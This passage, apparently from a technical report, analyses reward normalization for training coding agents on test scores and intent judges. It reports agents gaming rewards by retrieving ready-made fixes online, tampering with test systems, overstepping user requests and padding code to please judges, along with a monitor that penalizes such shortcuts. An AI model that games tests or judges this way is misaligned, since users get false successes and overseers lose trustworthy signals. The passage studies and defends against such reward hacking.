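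In the group with a single violation, GPDPO would recover a useful training signal. A careful pass dominates the pass that oversteps, because both do equally well on the tests but only the careful one stays within the request. A careful pass also dominates a careful failure. But neither the overstepping pass nor the careful failure dominates the other, since each is better on a different reward term, so GPDPO doesn't directly indicate which should rank higher.

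This gap matters most when no rollout both passes and stays within the user's request. If every passing rollout in a group oversteps and every failing one stays within the request, the hard filter drops the whole group and GPDPO has no pairs to compare, so the prompt produces no reward-driven update. That may be better than reinforcing the wrong behavior, but it leaves the conflict unresolved. Under joint normalization, unequal weights would resolve it by favoring one of the two goals. RLMR also resolves it, in favor of the user's constraints, by pushing violations below the group average.

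Ranking the pairs by total reward would fill this gap. When Xu and colleagues tried this, the smaller model's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 61.8%, slightly below GD2PO's. Their total reward combined correctness and length, so the result may not carry over to a carefully weighted intent term.

### Tests and judges that measure the wrong thing

The calculations so far treat the test score as task completion and the judge score as user intent. *The Verification Horizon* argues that every such score is only a proxy for what the user wants, and that training widens the gap between the two as the model learns to exploit it.

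The Qwen Team builds coding tasks from past changes to public software projects, and found that some tests check behavior unrelated to the task description or require a typo in the output. An agent that does exactly what the user asked fails such a test. The apparent conflict between intent and completion then comes from a faulty test, and changing the weight on the judge's score would not fix it.

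The team uses an AI agent to screen out bad tasks. On examples labeled by people, the agent's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 91% to 95% for checking whether instructions were clear and 75% to 81% for checking whether the tests matched them. Tasks that a model never solved were more often faulty, so a low pass rate may not mean that a task is hard. All-fail groups, where joint normalization gives the judge full influence, may therefore contain many bad tests.

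An agent can also pass good tests in ways the user would reject, such as looking up the original fix online. The Qwen Team added a monitor that searches each rollout for such shortcuts and penalizes them during training. The table shows averages over three coding benchmarks.

| Training | Passes without a shortcut | Passes with a shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitor | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
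| With monitor | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

The monitored model's test pass rate is almost eight points lower, but it scores 20 points higher on the measure closer to what a user wants. A developer who saw only the pass rate might conclude that the penalty had reduced task completion, when it had mostly removed false successes.

Judges can reward work that looks good over work that does what the user wanted. When the Qwen Team trained models on web pages with a judge that saw only the code and screenshots, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Using a judge that also received recordings of the page in use, with clicks and typed input, avoided this problem and gave better results. Like the first judge, a judge of user intent might reward appearances, such as a polished explanation of why an edit was necessary, even if the user had forbidden the edit. Giving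 that judge more weight would then make the agent better at justifying its edits. Normalization does not correct a badly specified reward, as Hu and colleagues say of their own method.

Users' reactions are a more direct measure of whether the assistant did what they wanted. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 work sessions between professional programmers and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each user reply for what it implied about the assistant's last turn. Of these replies, 20.0% were negative, 3.5% were positive and the rest were neutral. Among the negative replies, 57% were attributed to faulty execution and 21% to misunderstanding the request. The labels also record whether each complaint was fair, since users can be wrong.

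The team trained the assistant directly on these labels instead of building a reward model from them, because a stronger model would learn to exploit the reward model. The work therefore does not test how much weight a reward term based on these labels should have in a sum. Its results do show that intent and completion overlap in practice, since the most common complaint was that the assistant did the task badly.

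Balancing two scores therefore does not necessarily balance the goals they are meant to measure. If the tests can be passed with shortcuts and the judge favors long explanations, giving both scores equal influence encourages both shortcuts and length.

### Checks during training

Developers can catch many of these problems by logging each reward term's standard deviation within each group during training, along with the share of groups in which the term does not vary. The spread over the whole batch is less useful because it includes differences between prompts. A falling within-group spread in the intent score is a sign that user intent is losing influence under joint normalization in groups with mixed test results, and that per-term normalization may be magnifying noise.

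The correlation between each term and the advantage shows whether training is still improving that term. The theorems by Ichihara and colleagues give the expected values. Suppose the tests vary five times as much as the judge, as in the eight-rollout example, and the weights are equal. Under joint normalization, the judge's correlation with the advantage becomes negative once its correlation with the tests falls below −0.2. Rollouts that respect the user then tend to become less likely, even though the intent term has a positive weight. Under per-term normalization with two equally weighted terms, the judge's correlation with the advantage cannot become negative.

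The most direct check is to count how many of the passing rollouts that break an instruction get a positive advantage. Suppose the penalty for editing outside the request has a weight of 0.2, as in one version of the first bug-fix example, and the judge is left out. If four rollouts in a group pass and one of those four oversteps, that rollout gets an advantage of +0.68 under joint normalization. The penalty's weight would have to exceed 0.57 to make that advantage negative. Developers can calculate the break-even weight for their own data if they record the pass rate in these groups and how far each violation falls below the average intent score.

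This count needs a measure of violations separate from the judge in the reward. A program can list edited files and compare them with the ones the user allowed. For instructions that a program can't check, people can read a sample of passing rollouts. The Qwen Team similarly uses an AI reviewer, mainly on rollouts that pass or trigger the monitor, and adds new kinds of shortcut to the monitor as they appear.

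The GD2PO conflict ratio, the share of rollouts with some terms above average and others below, is also easy to log. It stayed high throughout training in the helpfulness and safety runs but soon fell in some tool-calling runs. A high ratio alone does not prove that the terms conflict, because two unrelated scores that each split the group in half would disagree in 50% of rollouts by chance. It is more informative to count rollouts that pass the task but score poorly on intent separately from those that fail but score well on intent, because only the first group contains cases where the agent completed the task but served the user poorly.

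Developers can also check which behaviors correlate with passing. In the Qwen Team's data, 60.0% of all rollouts passed, compared with 72.3% of those that retrieved a ready-made solution and 41.5% of those that tampered with the test system. A reward based on tests alone would tend to reinforce retrieving solutions, although only 4.3% of rollouts did this. Developers could make the same comparison for edits outside the request to see whether overstepping helps the agent pass, and so whether following user intent conflicts with task completion on their own tasks.
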